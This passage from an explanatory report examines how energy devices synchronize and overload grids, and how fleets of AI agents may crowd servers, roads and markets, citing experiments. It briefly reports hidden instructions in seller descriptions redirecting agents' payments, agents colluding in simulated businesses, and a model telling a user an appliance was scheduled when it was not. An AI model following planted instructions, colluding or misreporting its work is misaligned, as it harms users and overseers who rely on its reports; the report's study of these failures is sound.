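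The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would close this gap. A user could still cancel the delay, but it would return the next time the device was used. The 10-minute default and 30-minute capability would stay. From 31 December 2027, the rules would also cover smart home batteries and several kinds of electric heating, including most heat pumps. The changes for chargers would take effect six months after the regulations were made. In July 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero still expected to bring the legislation to Parliament later in the year.

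The draft exempts devices while a company is directly controlling them. This makes sense because a random delay could spoil a schedule that already spreads the load. The exemption also leaves the company's software as the only protection against a surge, so the government plans separate licence conditions for such companies.

Manufacturers and grid operators want different things from these rules. The trade body BEAMA has asked the government to minimize the charging delay, but Sygensys' figures suggest ten minutes is already too short for a large fleet.

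### Responses that can't wait

A delay of minutes is useless when the grid's frequency is falling and demand has to drop within seconds. The remedy then is to make the response gradual or give devices different thresholds, as Germany did with its solar inverters.

Britain could repeat Germany's mistake, this time with electric cars. Sygensys examined a planned connection rule that would make car chargers and other storage respond to low frequency. The simplest way to comply would be to program every charger to stop at 49.5 Hz and every car that can feed power back to do so at full output at 49.0 Hz. That would produce two steps of more than 10 GW each, far more than the rest of the system could balance. A rule that requires a smooth response would avoid this, and the devices would not need to communicate because each measures the frequency itself.

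Devices also need to stay connected during brief faults. Sygensys tested one charger and found that interrupting its supply for a tenth of a second stopped it until someone reset it by hand. Sygensys acknowledged that testing one product reveals little about the market, but a large fleet of such chargers would behave like the data centres in Virginia.

### Staggered tariffs

A staggered tariff gives different customers different cheap hours. It addresses the long peak that a random delay leaves. It suits chargers that already follow a tariff, because only the hours sent to them have to change.

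Suppose a supplier divides the million cars into four equal groups, whose cheap periods begin at 10:30 pm, midnight, 1:30 am and 3 am. Each car needs 86 minutes, so one group has almost finished when the next begins, and the peak falls from 7 GW to 1.75 GW. With a 10-minute random delay in each group, the load rises by 175 MW a minute, which is also below the rate that disturbed the British grid. Real cars need different amounts of energy, so the groups would overlap somewhat.

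Wu, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *New staggered time-of-use tariffs to mitigate the impact of electric vehicle charging*, analysed this idea on an Australian distribution network. With an electric car in every home and half the customers charging on a staggered tariff, the gap between the highest and lowest points of the average day's load shrank by 20%. With every customer on the tariff, the network could charge all the cars without overloading its transformers. These results depend on customers following the tariff they receive, and on the wiring and customer habits of this one network.

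The supplier also has to mix the groups within each street. If ten cars on one transformer all belong to the midnight group, they draw 70 kW together, even if the national load is well spread. Assigning homes to the four groups at random helps, but if all ten cars charge, there is still about a 31% chance that at least five are in the same group and together draw 35 kW or more. A supplier that knows which homes share a transformer can divide them evenly, but suppliers often lack that information, and neighbours may use different suppliers.

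Customers may object to paying different prices at the same hour, especially if their cheap period begins at 3 am. Letting them choose their period would be popular but could bring the peak back, because many would pick the earliest one. A supplier could rotate the groups each month or pay people a little more to take the later hours.

### Desynchronizing thermostats without a coordinator

Thermostats can start cycling together after a remote command, even without a common start time. In *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) designed a two-part method that lets air conditioners spread out their cycles again without communicating with one another.

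1. When a command changes the temperature setting, each thermostat temporarily narrows its own temperature band by a random amount. If the new band runs from 20 to 21 °C, one unit might switch at 20.1 and 20.9 °C and another at 20.3 and 20.7 °C. A unit with a narrower band has a shorter cycle, so the units drift apart. The bands then widen gradually to their normal size, to limit wear on the compressors.
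2. Each unit also picks a random moment in its cycle at which to switch. In every cycle it notes when the nearest switches before and after its own took place, and it moves its next switch to the midpoint between them. The unit with the earliest time stays fixed as a reference.

To see how the midpoint rule works, suppose four identical units with a 60-minute cycle start bunched together, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

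| Cycle | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 42.5 |

In the first cycle, Unit D moves to the midpoint between Unit C at 10 minutes and Unit A's next switch at 60. The switching times approach 0, 15, 30 and 45 minutes. Bendtsen and Sridharan proved that identical units always end up evenly spaced in this way.

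The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens. Each unit reacts only to its nearest neighbours, so the number of cycles needed to even out a large bunch grows with the square of the number of units. Shrinking the slowest-fading unevenness by 90% takes about 46 cycles with 10 units and nearly half a million with 1,000. In a large fleet, the random bands and random starting times must therefore do most of the spreading, and the midpoint rule only evens out the bunching that remains.

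In a simulation of 10,000 identical air conditioners whose temperature setting rose by half a degree, the method removed most of the swings within about one cycle. When the houses differed, it made the swings fade faster. A large first peak could still follow the command, so Bendtsen and Sridharan suggested planning the commands more carefully instead of sending a single step.

The midpoint rule would be hard to use outside a simulation, because each unit needs data on when the others switch. It could get this from changes in the total load, measured locally or broadcast by the electricity company. But individual switches would be hard to pick out, because with 10,000 units and a cycle of an hour and three-quarters, one switches on about every 0.6 seconds, and a real grid has kettles and ovens switching as well. The random bands need none of this data and would be much easier to install.

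### Power limits that change through the day

A network company can also limit how much power each home may take or send, and change that limit with conditions. Australians call this a dynamic operating envelope. A fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year, but a changing one can be higher at other times. Australian networks have used changing limits mainly for solar exports. In South Australia, a new solar home where the network is congested can choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW and a flexible one of up to 10 kW per phase.

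The same idea could protect the street of 16 homes with a 50 kW transformer. If other appliances use 30 kW at 7 pm, 20 kW is left for cars, or 1.25 kW for each charger. Most cars can't charge that slowly, because the standard minimum current of 6 amps is about 1.4 kW. Letting two cars at a time charge at 7 kW would work better. By 2 am other appliances might use only 10 kW, which leaves 2.5 kW for every car, enough to deliver 10 kWh to each in four hours.

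Each home can still follow any tariff or company within its limit. But the network operator needs up-to-date measurements or a good model of the transformer's load, and it has to know which homes the transformer serves. It also has to avoid raising every limit at once, or all the waiting cars will start charging together.

The method of sharing the capacity determines who faces the most restriction. British networks already vary the capacity available to some users, mostly small generators, under a system called active network management. One network company that Sygensys quotes allocated capacity by the date of each customer's application. That favours early applicants, and on a residential street the last family to buy an electric car would face most of the restriction. Equal shares or rotating turns would be fairer, though they would take capacity from people who already rely on it.

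### Paying companies to spread their demand

When several companies schedule car charging on the same local network, none of them sees the total load. Samende and colleagues propose that the network operator give each company a capacity allowance, based on its past demand and current conditions, and pay it to keep its fleet's load between 40% and 70% of that allowance.

Suppose a company manages 20 cars on one part of the network and has an allowance of 100 kW. Charging them all at once would draw 140 kW. To stay in the preferred band of 40 to 70 kW, it has to charge between six and ten at a time. Charging ten at a time, it can still give every car 10 kWh in under three hours.

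The company would receive a fixed fee for each kWh it uses within its allowance and a bonus for spreading its charging better. If it exceeded the allowance, it could lose part of the payment, unless the network had capacity to spare. The network wouldn't need to control any cars or know when their owners leave for work.

Samende and colleagues say they have shown that the service can reduce herding, but the trial has so far measured only uncoordinated charging, and they leave running the service in real time to future work. The payments could also be open to abuse, because an allowance based on past demand might reward a company for using more electricity while the operator is measuring it. A bonus for improvement has a different problem, which is that it pays least to a company that already spreads its charging well.

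### Central coordination

A household cannot tell how heavily loaded its transformer is, but a central coordinator can use that information, along with how much energy each car needs and when its owner leaves, to charge the cars in an order that suits everyone. In the Alberta trial, managed charging lowered peak demand on shared transformers, whereas the time-of-use reward raised it. The simpler remedies lack comparable evidence from real drivers.

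If the coordinator's computers or a major internet provider stop working, every device it manages loses its instructions at once. Sygensys found that chargers that lost their connection generally went back to ordinary charging until the battery was full. On the street of 16 homes, a coordinator might be holding most of the cars back to protect the transformer. If it failed, those cars would all return to ordinary charging, adding up to 112 kW.

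In a follow-up report for the operator, *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging "REV"* (2022), Sygensys warned that such a failure could affect the grid more than the loss of a power station or a line. It recommended that security standards cover these "digital contingencies" as well as faults in physical equipment.

The remedy therefore includes how a device behaves when it loses contact. The UK government proposed that devices carry on as they were if communications fail. It also proposed that, after a power cut, a device with a coordinator should cancel its old schedule, wait for new instructions and apply a random delay to anything that restarts in the meantime. These proposals would begin as voluntary guidance, and the government aimed to make them legal requirements from 2029.

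Coordination also concentrates data. A charging company learns when people are home and when they travel, while the grid operator may not know how many devices the company controls or where they are. Sygensys' follow-up report warned that, without such data on the devices, a fault in one manufacturer's chargers would be impossible to diagnose. Requiring companies to report the size and location of their fleets would help, and the operator wouldn't need to know when any individual travels.

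A company with hundreds of thousands of batteries can also move the price it trades at. It could hold some of them back to keep evening prices high, and competition law mostly works better against agreements between companies than against one company acting alone. Customers have some protection if they can leave. The British draft would require devices to keep their smart functions when the owner changes electricity supplier. A second set of rules, which the government planned to put before Parliament in 2027, would let the devices work with different coordinators.

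Two coordinators can also send conflicting commands to the same charger. Sygensys reported that, for a few early users, a charging company kept starting the car's charging and a home energy manager kept stopping it to protect the house's supply. The cars charged slowly, if at all, and the repeated switching could wear out the charger. A fixed order of priority avoids this, with safety limits first, then the coordinator's instructions, then the tariff.

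### Who waits, and who can refuse

Random delays share the waiting fairly over time because nobody is always last, but staggered tariffs do so only if the groups rotate. When heat pumps return in stages after a demand-response event, the homes that hold their heat longest may wait longest every time. This is efficient but puts more of the burden on the same families.

Delaying a car's charging by a few minutes hardly matters if the car is parked all night, but delaying heating can matter more. In its response to the British proposals, the charity Citizens Advice drew attention to people who need predictable warmth, struggle with complicated apps or can't easily change their routines. Households have no real choice unless they know they can opt out, and the charity also asked for clear explanations of how delays and overrides work.

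Under the draft rules, users could cancel each delay and override a company's control, and owners of electric heating could use it without its smart functions. More people may soon need those options, because the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero is considering whether households that receive government support for low-carbon equipment should go onto a flexible tariff unless they opt out.

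Letting owners override managed charging can also cause a surge. Owners in the Alberta trial overrode fewer than 1% of managed sessions, but the trial covered mostly ordinary nights. Sygensys warned of "panic charging" before a storm or a power shortage, when many people might override within the same few hours. Designers should therefore plan for many overrides at once and protect the shared equipment with a separate safety limit that individual owners can't switch off.

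### Matching remedies to failures

| Failure | Remedy | Information it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many devices start at the same moment | Random delay | Only the device's own clock and random draw | The full load still arrives if devices run for longer than the delay |
| A cheap rate creates a peak lasting hours | Staggered tariffs | Each customer's group, and ideally their transformer | Neighbours can land in the same group, and some people get inconvenient hours |
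| A local transformer is overloaded | Changing power limits or managed charging | The transformer's load and the homes it serves | Devices may all start if they lose contact |
| Devices catch up together after an event | Release in stages | How long each home takes to recover | The last homes wait longest |
| Thermostats cycle in step | Randomly narrowed temperature bands | The command that changes the setting | A large first peak can remain |
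| Price-following devices overshoot | Slower or partial responses, or bids before the price is set | How strongly demand and the price affect each other | Slower responses give less help in a short emergency |
| Pricing programs punish price cuts | Rules or market designs that weaken retaliation | How rivals respond to a forced price cut | Prices can stay high for other reasons, such as poor learning |
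| Automatic reactions trigger one another | Trading halts in markets, and gradual responses or varied thresholds on grids | Each threshold and how much it can switch | Selling can continue in markets that stay open, and old equipment may need refitting |

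## Judge how far the comparison holds for AI agents

Like a car charger, an AI agent can do its job well for one user with no information about the rest of the fleet. The lessons from energy controllers apply to such agents if they share a scarce resource, receive the same signals, react in similar ways, and act faster than people can correct them.

A fleet can meet some of these conditions and not others. If 100,000 agents all order the same toothpaste and the maker has plenty in stock, the orders don't strain the supply, although other brands lose sales. If they all try to book the same 40 restaurant tables for Friday evening, most of them fail, and tables elsewhere may stay empty.

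### Scarcity and shared signals

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one computing job to finish before a deadline. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. The agents could not communicate. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two.

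In one test, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose server A. The ten that A rejected switched to server B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents retried A, and the jobs finished sooner. Price-following controllers produce a similar swing, but they react to a price instead of a request count.

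In another test, server A failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. With nine jobs and one round left, every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each sent at least 212 of 216 requests to A. They completed about six jobs per group, although the two servers could have handled eight. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake. It sent most requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs per group.

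The cost of crowding depends on how scarce the capacity is. Suppose n jobs are waiting, h rounds remain, the popular server handles a jobs per round and the other handles b. If every agent chooses the popular server:

Jobs lost to crowding = min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

With n = 9, a = 6, b = 2 and one round left, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. The loss is zero with two rounds left (9 − 9), or with only six jobs waiting. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched these predictions exactly. A designer can therefore estimate the worst loss from identical choices before running any agents.

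### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. To rank candidates, a firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives every firm using it the same ranking.

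In an invented example, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 56%, 25% and 19%.

| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 41.3% | 82.5% |
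| Only one uses the algorithm | 45.1% with it, 39.3% without it | 84.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than before. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her. If the firms use separate evaluators, the second firm assesses the candidates independently.

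Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists for any level of human accuracy if the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. The loss can occur without any shock or breakdown. But they proved only that some more accurate algorithm causes it, not that every one does. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, firms sharing it would hire her 90% of the time.

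### Errors that different models share

Using several models avoids this problem only if the models really differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models often agree just by being right. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

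Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Some of this agreement could come from questions with one tempting wrong answer or from mistakes in the answer key, which would lead accurate models to give the same answers without any common flaw.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some exclusion is reasonable because some applicants suit the job less well.

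Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of Gemini models with one another.

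The variance formula for air conditioners also applies to a panel of judges whose judgments are correlated. N judgments with the same pairwise correlation r carry as much information as N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones. The six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so together they were equivalent to 6/3.2, or about 1.9, independent judges.

The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 in pairs that combined a leading model with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. A fleet that mixes those two kinds might therefore gain more from variety than one that mixes the best products of three companies, though it would give up some accuracy.

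Models from rival companies may be alike for several reasons. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points to overlapping training text, similar architectures and related methods of aligning models with what people want. Agents may also read the same search results and product listings, as competing battery apps may buy the same price forecast.

### From shared errors to shared actions

Two models can make the same mistakes in an exam and still book different restaurants, so a designer also needs to measure what agents do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions such as "name a city". Some participants earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different answer.

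When the goal was to match, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the goal was to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Among ten agents running the same model and trying to give different answers, that rate would mean about 12 matching pairs out of 45, compared with one or two among ten people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. The models' written reasoning often correctly described choosing something obscure as the strategy, but they tended to choose the same obscure thing. Making a long list and picking from it at random helped. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, reports the same contrast between matching and differing.

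Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared AI agents with people over many rounds of a traffic game. Commuters chose between two identical roads. A trip on either road took 20 + 80n/N minutes if n of the N commuters used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each morning, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. About half followed it, and trips averaged 64 minutes.

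The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same tip and switch. About 96% of the agents now used the same road, and trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone switched. Few did, and the crowding persisted through 100 rounds in all ten runs.

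Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Unlike the agents, these groups included some people who habitually followed the tip and others who habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

The warning also lengthened trips for other models, but by less. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, trips with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem. All the agents also had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

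Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found even less benefit from more capable models. Groups of three or four agents decided each round whether to use a shared resource, as in the El Farol problem. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that chose at random, with probabilities matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in roughly 26 to 31%. The comparison did not control for every other difference between the models, and most of them are now old.

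Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, described the positions of other agents either in numbers or as a histogram. Every group of GPT agents synchronized with the numbers, and none did with the histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when the pull towards the others was stronger. This is good evidence that agents from different companies behave differently, but a small change to an app's text could also synchronize a fleet that had behaved well in testing.

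### Agents that buy for users

Shopping agents show how a fleet of agents could redirect demand, though they rarely overload anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents bought meals or building work for customers and service agents sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. They ran on models that were current in 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models.

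Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, and got no value from an order that lacked even one of them. The researchers set the value of a suitable order at twice its average price. If a meal costs $20 on average, the right one is worth $40, so a customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. If the customer needed parking and the restaurant turns out to have none, the customer loses the $18.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Showing 100 search results instead of three lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

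The order in which offers arrived mattered most. Assistants accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. At the low end of that range, they accepted the third offer 13% of the time. A business could therefore gain more from a faster server than from better food. If a thousand assistants ask for offers at once, the fastest seller may get nearly all the orders and then run out of stock.

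Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied only the step where an agent chooses a product. The agent saw eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four and picked one for "a typical person". The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure the effect of each.

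Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products in the top row but favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, up from 4.5%. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chance. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

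Sellers can use this. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model reword one product's title without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three-quarters of the changes had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained 22 points.

The three models often disagreed about what to buy. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. Competition between AI companies would therefore preserve some variety in demand. But one company's update can shift demand across all its users at once. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, one watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, although no listing had changed. The preview version was 7% less likely to choose a product in the top row than an identical one below it, while the final release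 was 80% more likely.

Allouah and colleagues ran no matching test with people, so their results don't show that agents' demand is more concentrated than human demand. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* reviews early evidence that it is more concentrated, and describes the effect on whole markets as underexplored. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured sellers' influence in units of price. It found that AI shoppers respond to sellers' cues differently from people, that their responses are partly shared across models, and, again, that they strongly prefer what comes first. *BazaarBench* (2026) extends such tests to a second-hand market in which 100 agents both buy and sell for 30 simulated days.

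### Time to correct a mistake

A language model usually takes seconds to decide, which is slow compared with a trading program, but thousands of copies can decide at once. How much time people have to step in depends mainly on the task.

| Task | What is scarce | Signal the agents share | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tickets when sales open | Seats | The opening time | Seconds or minutes |
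| Sending jobs to computing services | Server capacity | Status pages | Minutes |
| Choosing a route to work | Road space | Traffic reports | Minutes |
| Buying household goods | Usually nothing | Listings, ratings and badges | Days, through returns |

These entries are rough judgments. Computing and traffic look most like the electricity grid, while ordinary shopping meets the fewest conditions.

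A correction can also prompt many agents to react at once. In five runs of the traffic game, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times in round 31. In that round, 86 to 98% of the agents changed roads, so the crowd moved to the other road. Trips became shorter only over the following rounds.

Trips were shorter when different agents got different messages. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all saw only travel times, 95 when all got the tip and warning, and 65 when five got the warning and the rest saw travel times. An operator that needs to correct a fleet could start with part of it, for the same reason that a supplier staggers its cheap hours.

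### What AI agents can do that thermostats can't

AI agents can follow a rule written in ordinary language, which makes some remedies easy to implement. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, and told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use server B and the rest to use server A. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule exactly and completed 7.5 of a possible eight jobs. Like the random delay in a car charger, the rule requires no communication between agents.

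A rule that covered only some of the agents was less reliable. When the rule sent agents with low numbers to server B and let the others choose freely, Haiku's groups improved from 6.0 to 7.3 jobs, but GPT-6 Luna's fell from 6.3 to 5.3 because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B.

Some agents used the numbers without any rule. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both completed 7.3 jobs when each agent in a group had a different number, but Sol completed 5.1 and Gemini 5.5 when all the agents in a group had the same number. The researchers used the same set of numbers both times and changed only the grouping. Haiku chose server A whatever its number, so a designer can't count on this effect. An account number or other identifier isn't a safe substitute for a random draw either. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*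 (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol turned an identifier into a decision by comparing its leading digits with a threshold, so agents with similar identifiers would choose alike.

Agents can also negotiate and explain their choices. The assistants in Microsoft's market learned about parking and prices by asking, and agents that share a server could in principle agree on who goes first. In one run of the traffic game, 89% of the reasons agents gave after the warning mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. An operator who read those reasons would have had a strong clue to the cause, whereas air conditioners can't give reasons. But the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it actually made its choice.

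The same abilities create new ways to fail. Unlike a thermostat, an AI agent can read a warning and decide to do the opposite of what it expects others to do. It can also believe a false notice, and one hidden instruction on a popular web page could sway every agent that runs on a vulnerable model. Agents that can negotiate can collude, as those running the simulated vending-machine businesses did. They might even communicate in ways nobody planned, so a designer can't assume they are independent just because nobody gave them a way to talk.

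People can learn to exploit a predictable fleet too. When 15 agents shared the two roads with five people, all of whom received the tip and warning, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. The overall average was 71 minutes, much better than in groups made up only of agents. A city that measured only that average would miss how much longer the trips were for people who used agents.

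Finally, an AI agent's actions have looser limits. In every energy example, a device's electrical rating caps its load, so a 7 kW charger can never draw 8 kW. An agent can retry, open more conversations or spend more money unless someone sets spending limits, request limits or a cap on open bookings. In Microsoft's market, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business that its search returned. If 100 customers' agents each did that with 100 results, they would send 10,000 first messages to place 100 orders.

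### Positions on collective risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large numbers of advanced agents will create new risks, and that they can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Crowding onto one server is miscoordination, and pricing programs that punish price cuts are colluding. Thermostats can't make threats or bargain, so conflict has no real counterpart among them. The report's seven risk factors include network effects, destabilising dynamics and "emergent agency", meaning that a group of agents may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.

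The experiments with servers and roads support this view on miscoordination. They are better evidence for the mechanism than for how large its effect is likely to be, because they are short games with simple choices, and much of the evidence comes from one research group in Tokyo.

Tomasev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people should design markets for agents before large numbers of agents start trading. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another, and call its openness to the human economy its permeability. Suppose agents trade computing time for credits that buy nothing else. If the price of computing time spirals upward, the damage stays mostly inside that market, whereas users bear the loss if the credits convert freely into money. Tomasev and colleagues want guardrails in place beforehand because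 agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise in real time.

Microsoft's results suggest that such design could help. A marketplace could hold all offers for ten seconds and then show them in random order. This would remove the reward for answering first, although Bansal and colleagues did not test it. But a sealed market is of little use to anyone, as Tomasev and colleagues acknowledge, and agents may leave a carefully designed market for one with fewer rules.

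Others doubt that similar algorithms are so dangerous, or expect ordinary institutions to contain the effects. The philosophical paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the stronger ones are not decisive. It accepts that several algorithms provide more information than one if they are equally good. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market, proves a limit on the losses, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers mainly concern decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so they offer little evidence about servers and roads, where the harm comes from crowding.

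*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a case closer to a fleet of agents. In its simulated freight market, language models chose carriers for companies shipping goods, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices. On the first day, the agents' choices were extremely concentrated. Whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's institutions and not on the mix of models. For example, agents have a reason to switch carriers when a popular one fills up or raises its price.

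This is a good reason not to project a first-day result years ahead. But a price can spread demand only if agents respond to it moderately. If they all leave the expensive carrier together, they will crowd the next one, as price-following batteries do. Institutions also need time to adjust, while a model update can change agents' preferences overnight. A marketplace that took six months to adapt its rankings to one version of a model might have to start again with the next.

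## Test a fleet of agents before and after release

Testing one agent can show a developer whether it books the right table or picks the cheapest hour to charge a car. But the test leaves out the causes of collective failure, which are competition from other agents for the same capacity and the effect of their combined choices on the price, queue or traffic report they all read next. In the server experiment, each agent that chose the recovered server acted on correct evidence, but nine chose it and it had room for only six.

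Developers can partly predict how a fleet will behave by running one agent many times, without running the whole fleet. Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent in a group the same prompt, so they could estimate from eleven groups how often the model chose each server and then predict the result for a twelfth. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages differed from the real ones by only 0.056 jobs. A developer could ask an agent the same question 200 times. If it gives one answer 190 times, 10,000 copies will send about 9,500 requests to the same place. But this test covers only a single simultaneous decision, not how the agents then react to the crowding they cause.

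### Home energy managers built on language models

Researchers have tested language models as home energy managers, but one home at a time. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a system that takes a request in ordinary language, looks up Austrian electricity prices and chooses start times for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. The system also reads the owner's calendar to work out when the car must be ready.

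The test consisted of 75 runs on one day with three open-weight models. When scheduling only the washing machine, every model found the cheapest time. With all three appliances, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in all five runs. Qwen-3-32B scheduled all three only once, and chose the wrong time for the car. GPT-OSS-120B never scheduled more than the washing machine.

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) ran a broader evaluation, with over 1,100 runs and five models. They used half-hourly British prices from 12 days and added tests in which the cheapest schedule conflicted with a deadline, a power limit or another constraint.

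| Model | Scheduled all three appliances | Found the cheapest schedule | Handled conflicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97% | 36% | 50% |

GPT-4o-mini always found the cheapest schedule on ordinary days but broke a 9 kW household power limit in every run that tested the limit. Claude and Gemini stated a 6:30 am deadline correctly, then chose a start time half an hour too late to meet it. In these tests, the models gave their commands in a fixed format. When the software had to extract commands from ordinary text, Claude sometimes reported to the user that an appliance was scheduled when it had not scheduled it. Jonah and colleagues recommend that a separate, conventional program check every schedule before any device acts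 on it.

Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a better score would not show how a street of such homes would behave. Each study models a single household, whose choices can't change the price or overload a shared transformer. El Makroum and colleagues leave the effect of millions of homes on the grid to future work.

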